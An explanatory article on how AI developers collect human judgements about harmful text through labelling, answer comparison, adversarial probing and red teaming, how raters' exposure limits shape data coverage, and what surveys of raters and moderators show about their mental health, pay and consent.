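# Protecting raters who handle harmful content for AI training, and the effect on what the data covers

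## Why people read harmful content to train AI models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, which contains threats, slurs, descriptions of torture and encouragement to suicide. A model that has learned from such text can produce more of it. Developers counter this partly with a second, far smaller dataset of people's judgements about particular pieces of text, such as whether a passage contains a threat or which of two answers is better. Companies and universities pay people, called raters, to make these judgements and, in some projects, to write harmful text themselves or provoke a model into producing it.

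Protecting raters mostly means limiting how much harmful material they see or write, and how severe it is. But material that no rater reads is usually missing from the data. If the limits are strictest for the worst kinds of harm, the finished model may be weakest at handling them.

Concern about this work predates chatbots. Volunteers policed the early online communities, and as social media grew, companies turned the task into an industry of paid moderators. In February 2019 the technology site The Verge reported that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators for Meta, Facebook's owner, have brought legal action in countries from Spain to Ghana, according to AFP (2025). Some of the same firms have also labeled data for AI training. Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, moderated content for Facebook,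 and in November 2021 OpenAI began sending it text to label, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. At DeepMind, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, cited work on moderators from 2018 and 2021 as reason to expect that their own raters might be harmed. At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, interviewed content moderation professionals before designing their task.

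People still do this work. Koebler (2026) describes Kenyans who train and moderate AI systems in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, and The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* describes women in small towns and rural areas who label violent and abusive material. Automation may have made the work that remains more disturbing. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locating Risk* that as machines take over routine labelling, people increasingly handle hate speech, traumatic material and simulated attacks.

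### Four jobs

The oldest job is labelling existing content. A rater reads a passage and marks which category of harm it belongs to, if any, such as threats or self-harm. Around three dozen Sama workers did this for OpenAI, split into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages, some well over 1,000 words long, in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70. Labellers don't choose what they read next and may spend all week on one subject. Some don't know the subject beforehand. Qian and colleagues open with a composite case in which a worker accepts a task about "emotion detection" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line.

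Comparing model answers is usually milder work. The rater reads an unfinished conversation and picks the best of several possible continuations. Most of the material is ordinary, with an occasional nasty reply among harmless ones. Raters can also be asked to pick the more harmful reply, as Ganguli and colleagues did when they showed raters two replies at each turn.

Those raters were also doing a third job, adversarial probing, in which a rater talks to a model to make it break a stated rule. Developers need probing because a reasonably well-behaved model seldom breaks rules unless a user pushes it. Glaese and colleagues found that their starting model produced harmful language only infrequently or when users pushed it. So they gave each rater one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, asked the rater to get the model to break it in conversation, and then asked the same rater whether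 it had. Red teaming is the open-ended form of probing. Ganguli and colleagues told 324 US crowdworkers to get an assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", offered some sample topics, and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk.

Red teamers write prompts as well as read replies, so they take part in harmful exchanges that a moderator would only view. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". The red teamer plays a malicious person, draws out the harmful reply, documents it and starts again. In one of their examples, a red teamer adopts the coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will produce racist content.

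In red teaming, the prober picks the subject and can avoid one that is too personally upsetting, whereas a reviewer who later grades the conversation reads whatever the prober came up with. The prober's choices also shape the dataset. About 50 of the roughly 300 people in the Anthropic study produced about 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly covers subjects that those 50 were willing to raise.

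The fourth job is writing examples from scratch. For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote and labeled about 40,000 entries over four rounds, while trying to trick a hate speech detector that the researchers retrained as they went. About 15,000 of the entries are perturbations, which are other entries altered to make the detector's task harder, and 54% of all entries are hateful. Because the writers choose every word, the content never surprises them, but they have to repeatedly think up abuse aimed at a particular group.

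One person often does several of these tasks. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team, and 25 of them did more than one.

### From one judgement to a model's behaviour

In an invented example, a user complains to a chatbot that its pancake recipe failed, and the model drafts two replies. Reply A explains the mistake with the baking powder in useful detail but adds that the user will regret complaining again. Reply B gives a shorter explanation and stays polite. A rater given the rule against threats marks reply A as breaking it and reply B as following it.

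Those two labels join thousands of others as training data for a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score another model's answers. Glaese and colleagues trained two kinds for Sparrow, their dialogue agent. The preference reward model learns from comparisons to estimate how much people would like a reply. The rule reward model estimates the probability that the agent broke a given rule in a conversation. Training adjusts this model until its probabilities match the raters' labels as closely as possible, and it can then score replies that no rater has read.

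Sparrow uses these scores in two ways. One is reranking, which happens at the moment of answering: the agent drafts eight replies, the reward models score them all, and the user sees only the winner. The combined score is

score = helpfulness × (k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ)^(1/n)

Here the preference reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, with an average reply at 0.5. Each k is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Suppose there are three rules, and both pancake replies score 0.98 on the first and 0.97 on the second. On the third, the rule against threats, reply A scores 0.20 and reply B scores 0.95. Reply A is more helpful, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the totals come to about 0.35 for A and 0.48 for B, so the user gets B, the polite reply.

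Suppose instead that raters had labelled very few threats, and that the rule reward model missed the one in reply A and gave that reply 0.90 for the same rule. With everything else unchanged, reply A scores 0.57 and wins, so the user gets the threat.

The other use is reinforcement learning. Sparrow writes a reply, the reward models score it, and the algorithm adjusts Sparrow's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward is the preference score plus the average of the rule scores. If the rule reward model misses some kinds of threat, the error does more damage here than in reranking, because Sparrow may learn to write them.

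The same labels can also train a safety classifier, a separate program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. It catches harmful output without changing the chatbot itself. OpenAI used the Kenyan labels this way, following the example of detectors that Facebook already ran. Perrigo reports that OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to check replies before they reached the user, and that the detector could also help remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

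### Why the data needs both broken and kept rules

A classifier of threats needs harmless examples as well as threats. It learns whatever separates the two sets, which may be the wrong thing if the examples are unbalanced. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened at OpenAI, where a classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and only 4 were safe, which probably explains the error. An earlier version flagged "black women" with high confidence.

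To address this, the team added matched pairs of examples. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The insult appears in both versions, and the word "black" may too, so the classifier can predict the label only from the combination. With 69,000 curated synthetic examples of this kind, the classifier's score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 when a classifier finds nearly all the harmful items and raises few false alarms.

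Each harm category needs its own pairs of harmful and acceptable examples, because the line between the two is different in each category. Markov and colleagues had to separate erotic text from sex education, hate speech from commentary that quotes it, and support for violence from neutral depictions of it. The most instructive acceptable examples are close to the line, so raters read disturbing text, such as accounts of killings, even when they mark it acceptable.

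The total size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its quality, which depends on how fully the data covers each harm category, including its severe cases, its languages and the people it targets. The OpenAI figures show how uneven this coverage can be. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.698 on sexual content in real user traffic but 0.063 on self-harm, which is close to useless. The synthetic examples raised the self-harm score only to 0.086, but it reached 0.621 after the team added 60,000 labelled samples from real traffic. Language coverage was also limited, with only about 5% of the training samples in languages other than English.

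### Three reasons for having little data

The categories that are hardest to read about tend to be those where a model's failure does the most harm. The text sent to Nairobi included child sexual abuse, suicide and torture, and Pendse and colleagues list suicide and child abuse material among the harms that unchecked model output can cause. There are exceptions, such as bad financial advice, which can ruin a user but will upset hardly anyone who labels it. But when a category is both distressing and dangerous, a project that limits what its raters read in proportion to their distress will collect the least data on the most harmful failures.

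Rater well-being is only one of the reasons why a dataset may be thin on some harm, though, and the remedies differ.

The most common and least dramatic reason is that harmful content is rare. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. To find more examples, they used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next, favouring items that look harmful or that it classifies with low confidence. In their experiment, this raised the share of violent or threatening hate in the selected items from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from roughly one in 3,300 to one in 150. But it also raised the share of items with any harmful label from 3.4% under random selection to about 40%. A rater who reads the same number of items therefore sees about twelve times as many harmful ones, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss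 at length.

The law prohibits collecting some harmful content. Possessing or creating child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States, and OpenAI points out that this makes it illegal to red team a model with such material, even if it is simulated. The Tech Coalition, an online child safety industry group, notes that testers may instead focus on content and scenarios they can test lawfully. Governments can also change the law to permit some testing. In the United Kingdom, which has the same prohibition, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped shape legislation that lets authorised organisations test, under strict conditions, whether models can generate such material.

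Data scarcity that results from protecting raters is different because the developer chooses it. The material exists, or a prober could produce it, and the law allows people to read it, but the developer caps how many examples it collects for one harm category (a data budget) or lets raters skip a subject without penalty. Glaese and colleagues did both, and reported less data for some rules as a result. The developer can adjust the trade-off between rater well-being and data coverage by changing the limits, using different raters, softening the material or replacing the human with a model.

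Accounts conflict about why Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo attributes the decision to the traumatic nature of the work, and one employee recalled managers saying they didn't want to expose staff to such content again. Sama itself cited a pilot project to collect images, for which OpenAI had sent instructions that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and called the episode a miscommunication. Four employees said their managers had told them the reason was bad publicity over Sama's work for Facebook.

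## What exposure does to raters: the evidence

People can develop symptoms of trauma from other people's suffering without having been in danger themselves. Psychologists call this secondary traumatic stress and have documented it in police officers, social workers and lawyers. Content moderators can develop it too. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to a Barcelona clinic after five years of moderating material that included sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She also feared intensely for her son's safety. Psychotherapy and an antidepressant helped only partly.

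A single case shows how bad the harm can get, but not how common it is. This patient had also looked at images, whereas most raters who help train chatbots read and write text. The little evidence on these raters comes mostly from short questionnaires that AI developers attached to their own data collection. Nearly all the clinical research is about moderators and police investigators, many of whom see graphic images and video.

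### Surveys of raters who work with text

The most worrying figures come from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an early DeepMind project. Contractors on Google's internal labelling platform read short passages written by language models and marked how toxic they were. The material was mild by a moderator's standards. It included insults, profanity and threats, but the researchers capped the share of passages that an automatic classifier rated as probably toxic at 30%. Even so, 30.2% of the raters said the task hurt their well-being "much more" than similar tasks without negative language, 32.1% said "a bit more", 26.4% said "the same" and 11.3% said "less". The percentages fit a group of 53 people, 33 of whom reported a greater effect.

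Raters answered this question after their first 100 items and then about every two hours and 45 minutes, so most of them answered several times. The researchers counted only each rater's most negative answer, so a rater who felt bad once counts the same as one who felt bad throughout.

The raters who worked on Sparrow made far fewer complaints. Glaese and colleagues first ran two pilots of adversarial probing, with 20 and 100 raters. Seven raters said the task affected them less than similar tasks without harmful language, seven said about the same, and all the others thought they hadn't encountered any harmful language. DeepMind went ahead with the work and asked the question again after every task that involved a harm rule. Probers reported a greater negative effect in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%), as did 13 of the 209 raters (6.2%) who read finished conversations and judged whether they broke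 a rule.

One prober commented, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and DeepMind then added to the instructions that it didn't take the conversations as evidence of anyone's beliefs. Another rater pointed out that just being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. Among those who judged conversations, two had skipped one about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Skipping didn't fully protect them, because they could do so only after reading the conversation.

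Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic surveyed the Upwork freelancers who reviewed red-team conversations. After every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, reviewers could rate ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The survey received 49 responses from a pool of 15 reviewers. The average rating was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active. Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work.

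These averages are only partly reassuring. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses adds up to about 15 points, which could mean 15 slightly upset responses or four very upset ones. The survey was also optional, and the researchers sent it by hand through the Slack channel where they talked to the reviewers every day. The responses were anonymous, but a reviewer who disliked the work may still have preferred not to answer.

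### Why the percentages differ so much

If the figures are taken at face value, the task troubled 62% of the raters in the 2021 project and at most 6% of those who worked on Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues found the gap surprising. They suggested that mixing harmful with harmless rules and letting raters skip tasks might have helped, but they hadn't tested this. These measures can't be the whole explanation, because the raters in the 2021 project also read mostly harmless text and could switch to other work or opt out altogether.

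Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. The 62% is a share of people, whereas the 2.3% for Sparrow's probers is a share of surveys. Suppose a rater fills in ten surveys and has a 2.3% chance of reporting a greater effect on each. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, so counting each rater by their worst answer would give about 21% instead of 2.3%. Real answers aren't independent, since a person who minds the work will probably say so repeatedly. The true difference is therefore smaller, but counting surveys instead of people still widens the gap. This can't explain the low figure for those who judged conversations, 6.2%, which Glaese and colleagues give as a share of raters.

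The Sparrow percentages also include people who had nothing to react to. In the pilots, only 14 of 120 raters thought they had seen harmful language. The paper doesn't report the share for the main collection. If it was the same, about 62 of the 533 probing surveys came from people who had noticed harmful language, and the 12 complaints would equal almost a fifth of those surveys.

The raters and the material also differed. The 2021 raters were contractors who did labelling as a job, while Sparrow's were British crowdworkers with university degrees. Anthropic's reviewers read conversations that someone had deliberately steered towards harm. They weren't surveyed about how this work compared with other tasks, so nobody can convert the survey's averages into a percentage of reviewers who felt worse. In all three projects, the people most upset by the work were the most likely to leave, and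 raters who have left don't fill in later surveys. Some contractors in the 2021 project opted out, but Welbl and colleagues don't say how many.

We can still reasonably conclude that mildly toxic text bothers many raters at least some of the time. The three surveys can't establish whether it makes anyone ill, because none of them measured symptoms.

*HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025), a laboratory study, had 80 people in South Korea each moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, in about an hour. Only 11 had moderated before. Self-reported negative emotion and fatigue rose during the session in every group, including those that read softened versions of the comments. No group read only harmless comments, so part of the rise, especially in fatigue, may simply come from judging 100 comments in a row. The study ended with the session, so we don't know whether the effects lasted until the next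 day.

### Symptoms in moderators and investigators

Professional moderators do this work for months or years, and researchers have measured their symptoms with standard questionnaires. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The high response rate matters because the researchers' earlier surveys, which were open, anonymous and online, may have attracted the people who were suffering most.

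Their main measure was the CORE-10, ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of the moderators, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and 33.75% scored 13 or more, a level that suggests clinical depression. On a separate scale, 28.8% had low well-being. The earlier online sample was more distressed, with 34.6% in the moderate-to-severe range and 47.6% scoring 13 or more, but its well-being was about the same.

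The moderators' average CORE-10 score was 10.7, against 4.7 in a general-population sample of 535 adults. The difference is large, but the content may not account for all of it. The moderators were mostly men in their twenties and thirties, nearly two thirds of them in Asia, and their working conditions also differed from those of the general population. A better comparison would be with people who do similar shift work at the same company without the harmful content. The survey offers only limited evidence of this kind. Of the moderators, 89 had previously worked in customer support, and half of these said their well-being had improved since the move. Spence and DeMarco hadn't expected this, and suggest that the counselling service the company tailored to moderators' work may be the reason.

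The best figures on people who look at the most graphic material come from law enforcement. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) cites a finding that 25% of an American task force on internet crimes against children reported high levels of secondary traumatic stress. Some of these investigators also deal with victims and offenders in person, which may be worse than looking at files. In a study of forensic staff, those who went to crime scenes had more symptoms than those who stayed in the laboratory, though both groups had moderate levels. Woodhams and Duran found no other study of how common the condition is among people who are exposed to trauma only indirectly, as raters are.

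None of this research compares text with images directly. In Spence and DeMarco's sample, 76.9% of moderators had seen hate speech and 34.4% child sexual abuse material, and the results don't separate the two. The evidence of lasting illness, including the Barcelona case, is clearest for graphic material. Some protections for that material don't transfer easily to text, such as the image modification that Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) study in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. There is hardly any direct evidence about raters who read descriptions of torture or suicide all day, whose material falls somewhere between the mild text of the AI projects and the images that investigators see.

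### Whether more exposure brings more symptoms

If harm rises with exposure, a developer can reduce it by spreading the same material over more people. Spence and DeMarco report such a relation. They asked moderators how often they saw content they found distressing, then compared three groups by frequency, controlling for age, sex, location and time in the job. Those who saw it daily scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On a secondary trauma scale running from 17 to 85, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points. General well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

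The researchers call this a dose-response effect, but nearly all of the difference is between people exposed daily and everyone else. The weekly or monthly group and the least exposed group differ by only about 0.2 points on each scale. If this pattern holds elsewhere, giving raters a few days a week without distressing content would help them more than slightly reducing the amount they see every day.

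The measure has a problem, though, because the moderators themselves decided what counted as distressing. A moderator who is already anxious or depressed will probably find more of the same material distressing, and so report more exposure. Some of the link between exposure and symptoms may therefore exist because symptoms increase reported exposure.

*The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* used more objective counts of exposure and found a much weaker link to symptoms. It covers 500 American investigators, almost all of whom worked on internet crimes against children. Years in this work and days per month spent viewing the material had practically no relation to depression and anxiety (coefficients of 0.02 for each) or to trauma symptoms (−0.01 and −0.03). Viewing a high number of still images per month had a slightly stronger relation, at 0.08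 for depression and anxiety and 0.04 for trauma symptoms.

The images may still do harm despite these results. Both studies are cross-sectional, meaning the researchers questioned everyone only once. Such a study includes people who could stand the work for twenty years but misses those who became ill after two and left. If enough of them have left, exposure and symptoms can look unrelated even when exposure makes people ill. A single survey also cannot establish whether moderators were healthier before they started, or whether symptoms appear long after exposure, as they sometimes do with secondary trauma.

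### Coping, counselling and colleagues

Research on what helps has the same difficulty. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who dealt with problems actively, for example by making a plan, had less distress and less secondary trauma, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or drinking, had more of both. The article is inconsistent about emotional coping, which includes seeking comfort from others, first reporting less distress and then more. The researchers recommend training in active coping. But planning and solving problems are easier for people who aren't depressed, so some moderators may cope actively because they are healthier to begin with.

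The evidence on counselling is weak too. Moderators who used the company's well-being service had less secondary trauma than those who never did, but about the same levels of general distress and well-being. In the researchers' earlier work, use of such services had no significant relation to any of the three. Counselling may do little, or it may help people who were worse off to begin with, and so had the most reason to go, return to average. Of the moderators surveyed, 40% believed the service had improved their mental health, and 60.6% said it made them feel valued or heard.

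Nearly a third of the moderators had at least some concern about whether the service was confidential, and they had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower well-being than the rest. *Protecting the Protectors*, a study of British police officers and staff who investigate child sexual abuse material, found that people who reported more barriers to getting support also tended to cope by withdrawing (a correlation of 0.45) or by ignoring the problem (0.44). If avoidance is linked to distress among police staff, as it is among moderators, a service that waits for people to come forward will miss many of those who need it most.

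Talking to colleagues may help more than formal services do. Pendse and colleagues report that among moderators, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using services was not. On the advice of content moderation professionals, Anthropic tried to provide this kind of contact through a shared Slack channel for reviewers. The reviewers' low scores are consistent with a benefit, but Anthropic had no comparison group without the channel. Raters on crowdwork platforms usually have no colleagues to talk to.

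### Following moderators over time

Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to find out whether symptoms build up. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* with 311 full-time moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Most were in Southeast Asia, and they mainly reviewed highly graphic or otherwise egregious material. All could attend a resilience programme during paid working time, which included exercises in calming the nervous system and managing inner speech. Attendance was 80–90%.

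The surveys ran from May 2022 to November 2023. Secondary traumatic stress hardly changed. The 131 moderators who completed all three rounds averaged 20.2, then 20.4, then 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or below is low, and the differences were not statistically significant. Burnout rose by 1.2 points and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6, both on scales from 10 to 50, while resilience fell by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 40. These three changes were statistically significant but small.

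The researchers believe the programme probably contributed to this stability. They had no comparison group because they considered it unethical to withhold support from people at known risk. Instead, they compared their results with earlier studies of moderators. But TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test meant to pick people who can tolerate the work. The moderators in the earlier studies may not have passed such a test, so the results can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the hiring.

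The timing of the surveys is another weakness. The moderators had already been in the job for two months on average at the first survey, so any harm from the first weeks is part of the baseline. Although the surveys span 18 months, the 131 went from an average of 2.3 months in the job to 13.6, a follow-up of about 11 months, whereas the Barcelona patient had worked for five years.

Of the 311 moderators, 180 have no third survey. Some had joined too late to reach it, and others may have stopped answering or left the company, but the researchers don't know how many fall into each group. At the second survey, the 131 who went on to complete the third averaged 20.4 for secondary traumatic stress and 17.7 for burnout. The averages for the other 180, calculated from the published figures, were about 22.3 and 19.4. They were doing somewhat worse, so the final scores would probably have been higher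 with them included. The sample also excludes moderators who quit in their first few months, because everyone in it completed the second survey, at five to ten months.

All six researchers work for TaskUs, which has an interest in showing that its moderators are well. They state that they had no part in delivering the programme or managing the participants, and they disclose most of these limits. Still, the study supports only the claim that screened moderators who stayed for about a year, with paid time for support, did not get much worse on average.

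### The strain of playing an abuser

Red teamers might be at greater risk than moderators, because they take part in the abuse. Pendse and colleagues make the fullest case for this, mostly by analogy. American veterans who killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for how much violence they had experienced. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt and shame that come from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs.

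Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming can be stressful even when red teamers know they are hurting nobody. They point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner for wrong answers. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. Stress also rose, though less, when the learner communicated only by text, which is close to a red teamer's situation. But a racing heart during an experiment is much less serious than an illness, and the experiment did not test the effects of months of such work.

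Direct evidence from red teamers is scarce. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, drawn from press accounts and a study by Zhang and colleagues. Only nine of the 67 people surveyed in that study and seven of the 22 interviewed did any red teaming, and most of these also moderated or labelled content. The evidence shows that some red teamers suffer in these ways, but the sample is far too small to estimate how common this is, and it is hard to tell which of their jobs was responsible.

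The Sparrow surveys seem to point the other way, since the percentage of complaints was lower for probing than for reading. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of surveys and the other a share of raters. Probers could also choose their approach, and they mostly failed to get anything nasty out of the model. DeepMind's question was about exposure to "the language in this task", so a prober who felt guilty about what they had typed could truthfully answer that the language hadn't affected them. The guilt would then show up only in the comment box, as it did for at least one rater.

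A skilled red teamer may fare worse than these probers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that a red team's success depends on uncovering increasingly harmful content. The people who are best at the job will therefore see the most of it, and a survey that weights every participant equally could easily miss any harm to them.

### No established safe dose

No study so far supports a safe limit on exposure, whether in items or minutes a day. To find one, researchers would have to record how much each person saw and how severe it was, compare people with different amounts of exposure, and follow all of them, including those who quit. The AI projects didn't relate symptoms to the amount each rater read. Spence and DeMarco recorded the frequency of exposure but not its quantity or severity. Savio and colleagues could not group moderators by the severity of their material,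 because even teams with milder work regularly received some of the worst content.

The closest evidence for a threshold is the gap between moderators exposed daily and those exposed less often in Spence and DeMarco's survey, which covered one company and relied on moderators' own judgement of what was distressing. This gap is a reason to give raters days off from harmful material, but it can't justify any particular quota.

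People also differ a great deal in how exposure affects them. Of the 46 moderators in that survey who saw distressing content every day, 16 still had healthy or low distress scores. In the 2021 DeepMind project, about a third of the raters said that fairly mild text affected them much more than ordinary work did. Any single limit on exposure will therefore be too loose for some raters and stricter than others need.

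## Choosing, informing and paying the raters

People differ so much in what they can tolerate that every project relies partly on its raters to refuse material that is bad for them. A right to refuse is easy to write into the instructions, but whether raters can use it depends mostly on what the developer decides before collecting any data: who employs the raters, how they are paid and what they know about the work when they agree to it.

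### Employees, contractors and crowdworkers

A developer can employ raters directly, hire an outsourcing company that manages its own staff, or post tasks on a crowdwork platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers on these platforms choose individual tasks, and the developer often doesn't know who they are.

Employees are the easiest to support. The developer can start them on milder material and move someone who is struggling to another project without ending their income. An organisation that runs its own platform and designs its own tasks can also build preparation into hiring, as Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) note in *Worker Discretion Advised*. Because employees tend to stay, their managers can notice when someone changes. But employees usually cost the most, and some will hesitate to refuse work from the person who decides their promotion.

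Outsourcing companies can offer much of the same support to larger teams at lower cost. TaskUs, for example, ran its resilience programme for moderators during paid working time. But the developer doesn't manage these raters and learns about their treatment mainly from the contractor, which has an interest in describing it favourably. The raters may also lose their jobs when the contract ends.

Crowdwork is quick to set up and often cheap. Crowdworkers can refuse a task by not accepting it, provided the description is detailed enough for them to decide. But they seldom have a counsellor or colleagues to turn to, and nobody tracks their total exposure. A crowdworker could label suicidal messages for one client in the morning and hate speech for another in the afternoon, and each client would know only about its own short task.

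Developers can make up for some of this, as Anthropic tried to do with its Slack channel for freelancers. One platform representative told Qian and colleagues that the platform had once given red teamers access to mental health professionals. The researchers still ask whether crowdworkers should do sensitive work at all. They don't reject the practice, but suggest longer, more collaborative tasks with more context and more chances to opt out. The case against crowdwork is strongest for the most severe material, because symptoms can appear long after the client has lost contact with the worker.

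Developers also have to decide whom to admit. The same representative wanted to reserve tasks about self-harm for people with relevant experience, and thought that someone who worked in counter-terrorism, for instance, would be better prepared. Several task designers, the people who write and post crowdwork tasks, objected that they needed a diverse group. One designer whom Qian and colleagues interviewed for *Locating Risk* could have used a filter on Prolific to restrict a task to workers who had opted into sensitive content, but left it off because the study needed people who were "sensitive to a particular extent". Leaving the filter off may give a truer picture of how ordinary people react, but it also shows the material to people who never opted in.

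Letting raters screen themselves works only if they know their own limits. In the co-design sessions for *Worker Discretion Advised*, one worker said they didn't realize they never wanted to see people getting injured until a task showed them a violent fight. Another had become used to harmful content, and one designer worried that this numbness stops workers from noticing how they are doing. Some preferences collected only at sign-up will therefore be wrong or go out of date.

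### Why pay by the item discourages skipping

A rater who is paid 50 cents a passage and labels 30 passages an hour earns $15 an hour. If six of those passages are about suicide and the rater reads each one before skipping it, the rater labels only 24 in that hour and earns $12, assuming reading takes most of the time. Skipping then cuts the rater's pay by a fifth, even if the instructions promise that it carries no penalty.

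A quota has a similar effect on salaried raters. Perrigo reports that Sama paid its labellers a monthly salary plus commission for meeting targets such as speed and accuracy. Workers gave figures of up to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which would leave just over two minutes per passage, without breaks. If skipped passages don't count towards such a target, a labeller who skips many falls behind.

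Paying raters for their time removes this cost, because they earn the same whether they label a passage, skip it or take a break afterwards. This works only if the developer pays for all of their time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. Only 30% of those surveyed received pay when no tasks were available, and 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Eight more hours of unpaid waiting would lower that to about $11.76 an hour. In a job like this, a rater who skips a task may go straight back to unpaid waiting.

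A strict time limit for each item can put hourly workers under much the same pressure as pay by the item. Some of the workers surveyed had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Developers take some risk when they pay raters for their time, since a rater could skip nearly everything and still collect a full wage. They can budget for some skipping and look into unusual cases, as long as raters don't experience this as punishment. If developers don't pay for time, raters lose money when they refuse items, and raters usually have much less money than developers.

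On crowdwork platforms, clients commonly pay only for finished tasks. One designer in the *Locating Risk* interviews assured workers that quitting halfway wouldn't affect them negatively, but those who quit received no money. A worker in the co-design sessions described finishing a task that had become distressing because they felt they had "no option". Several workers asked for partial pay for unfinished tasks. One designer agreed this was reasonable and said they would still want to use the unfinished data. Even with partial pay, a worker who stops ten minutes into an hour-long task may have to find other work for the remaining fifty.

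Extra pay for harmful content is harder to judge. Four of the 11 workers in the co-design study suggested rates of $30 to $50 an hour, while one reported earning $12.50. Some designers were willing to pay more, but one feared that a bonus would attract people whom the content would hurt. Another proposed not advertising the bonus, which would reduce the temptation but also hide information that workers reasonably want before accepting the work.

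A bonus for handling harmful content also makes it expensive for raters to move to other work. Sama's junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the content was explicit. Anyone who moved to harmless work at the same basic salary would have lost almost 30% of that income. A developer could avoid this by continuing to pay the bonus for some time after a rater asks to move. One platform representative suggested that workers who decline a harmful question answer five extra harmless ones for the same pay.

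### What a useful warning says

Raters can give informed consent only if they know before they start what they will see, how it might affect them and what happens if they stop. A warning such as "This task may contain sensitive content" covers almost none of this. A better warning for an invented task might be: "You will read 100 chat messages. About ten describe suicide or self-harm, some in detail. There are no images. Some people find these messages upsetting for days. You can skip any message or stop at any time, and we will pay you for the full hour."

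Qian and colleagues explored such choices with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of two platforms. They met each participant separately, partly so that workers could speak freely about designers and platforms, and each session lasted about an hour. After discussing real tasks, they showed participants mock-ups that varied how specific a warning was, how much control workers had over their exposure and how much help designers got in writing the warning. The vaguest warnings only labelled a task as sensitive or explicit. More specific ones named the category of harm and the medium, such as text or images, and the most specific added examples and a severity scale.

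Workers mostly wanted detail about what a task contained. They also considered pay and whether a task looked fun, but many said that content warnings helped them decide what they could handle. The word "sensitive" was a poor guide because participants disagreed about what it meant. One designer took it to mean private information about the workers, another thought of subjects such as cyberbullying that upset only some people, and a third thought of Netflix's warnings about nudity and violence. A platform representative suggested adding probabilities, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain type of content. This would help with rare harms, where a category label alone makes a task look worse than it is.

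A warning in the task listing lets people avoid the task before they have put any time into it. A consent page can then give the details, and a reminder during the task helps people who misjudged how they would react. Platforms can also ask about preferences at sign-up, but workers expected platforms to act on the answers. One mock-up included a question about whether the worker was willing to see sensitive material, with a note that the platform couldn't fully guarantee to keep it away. A platform representative admitted that such statements give the company "some cover".

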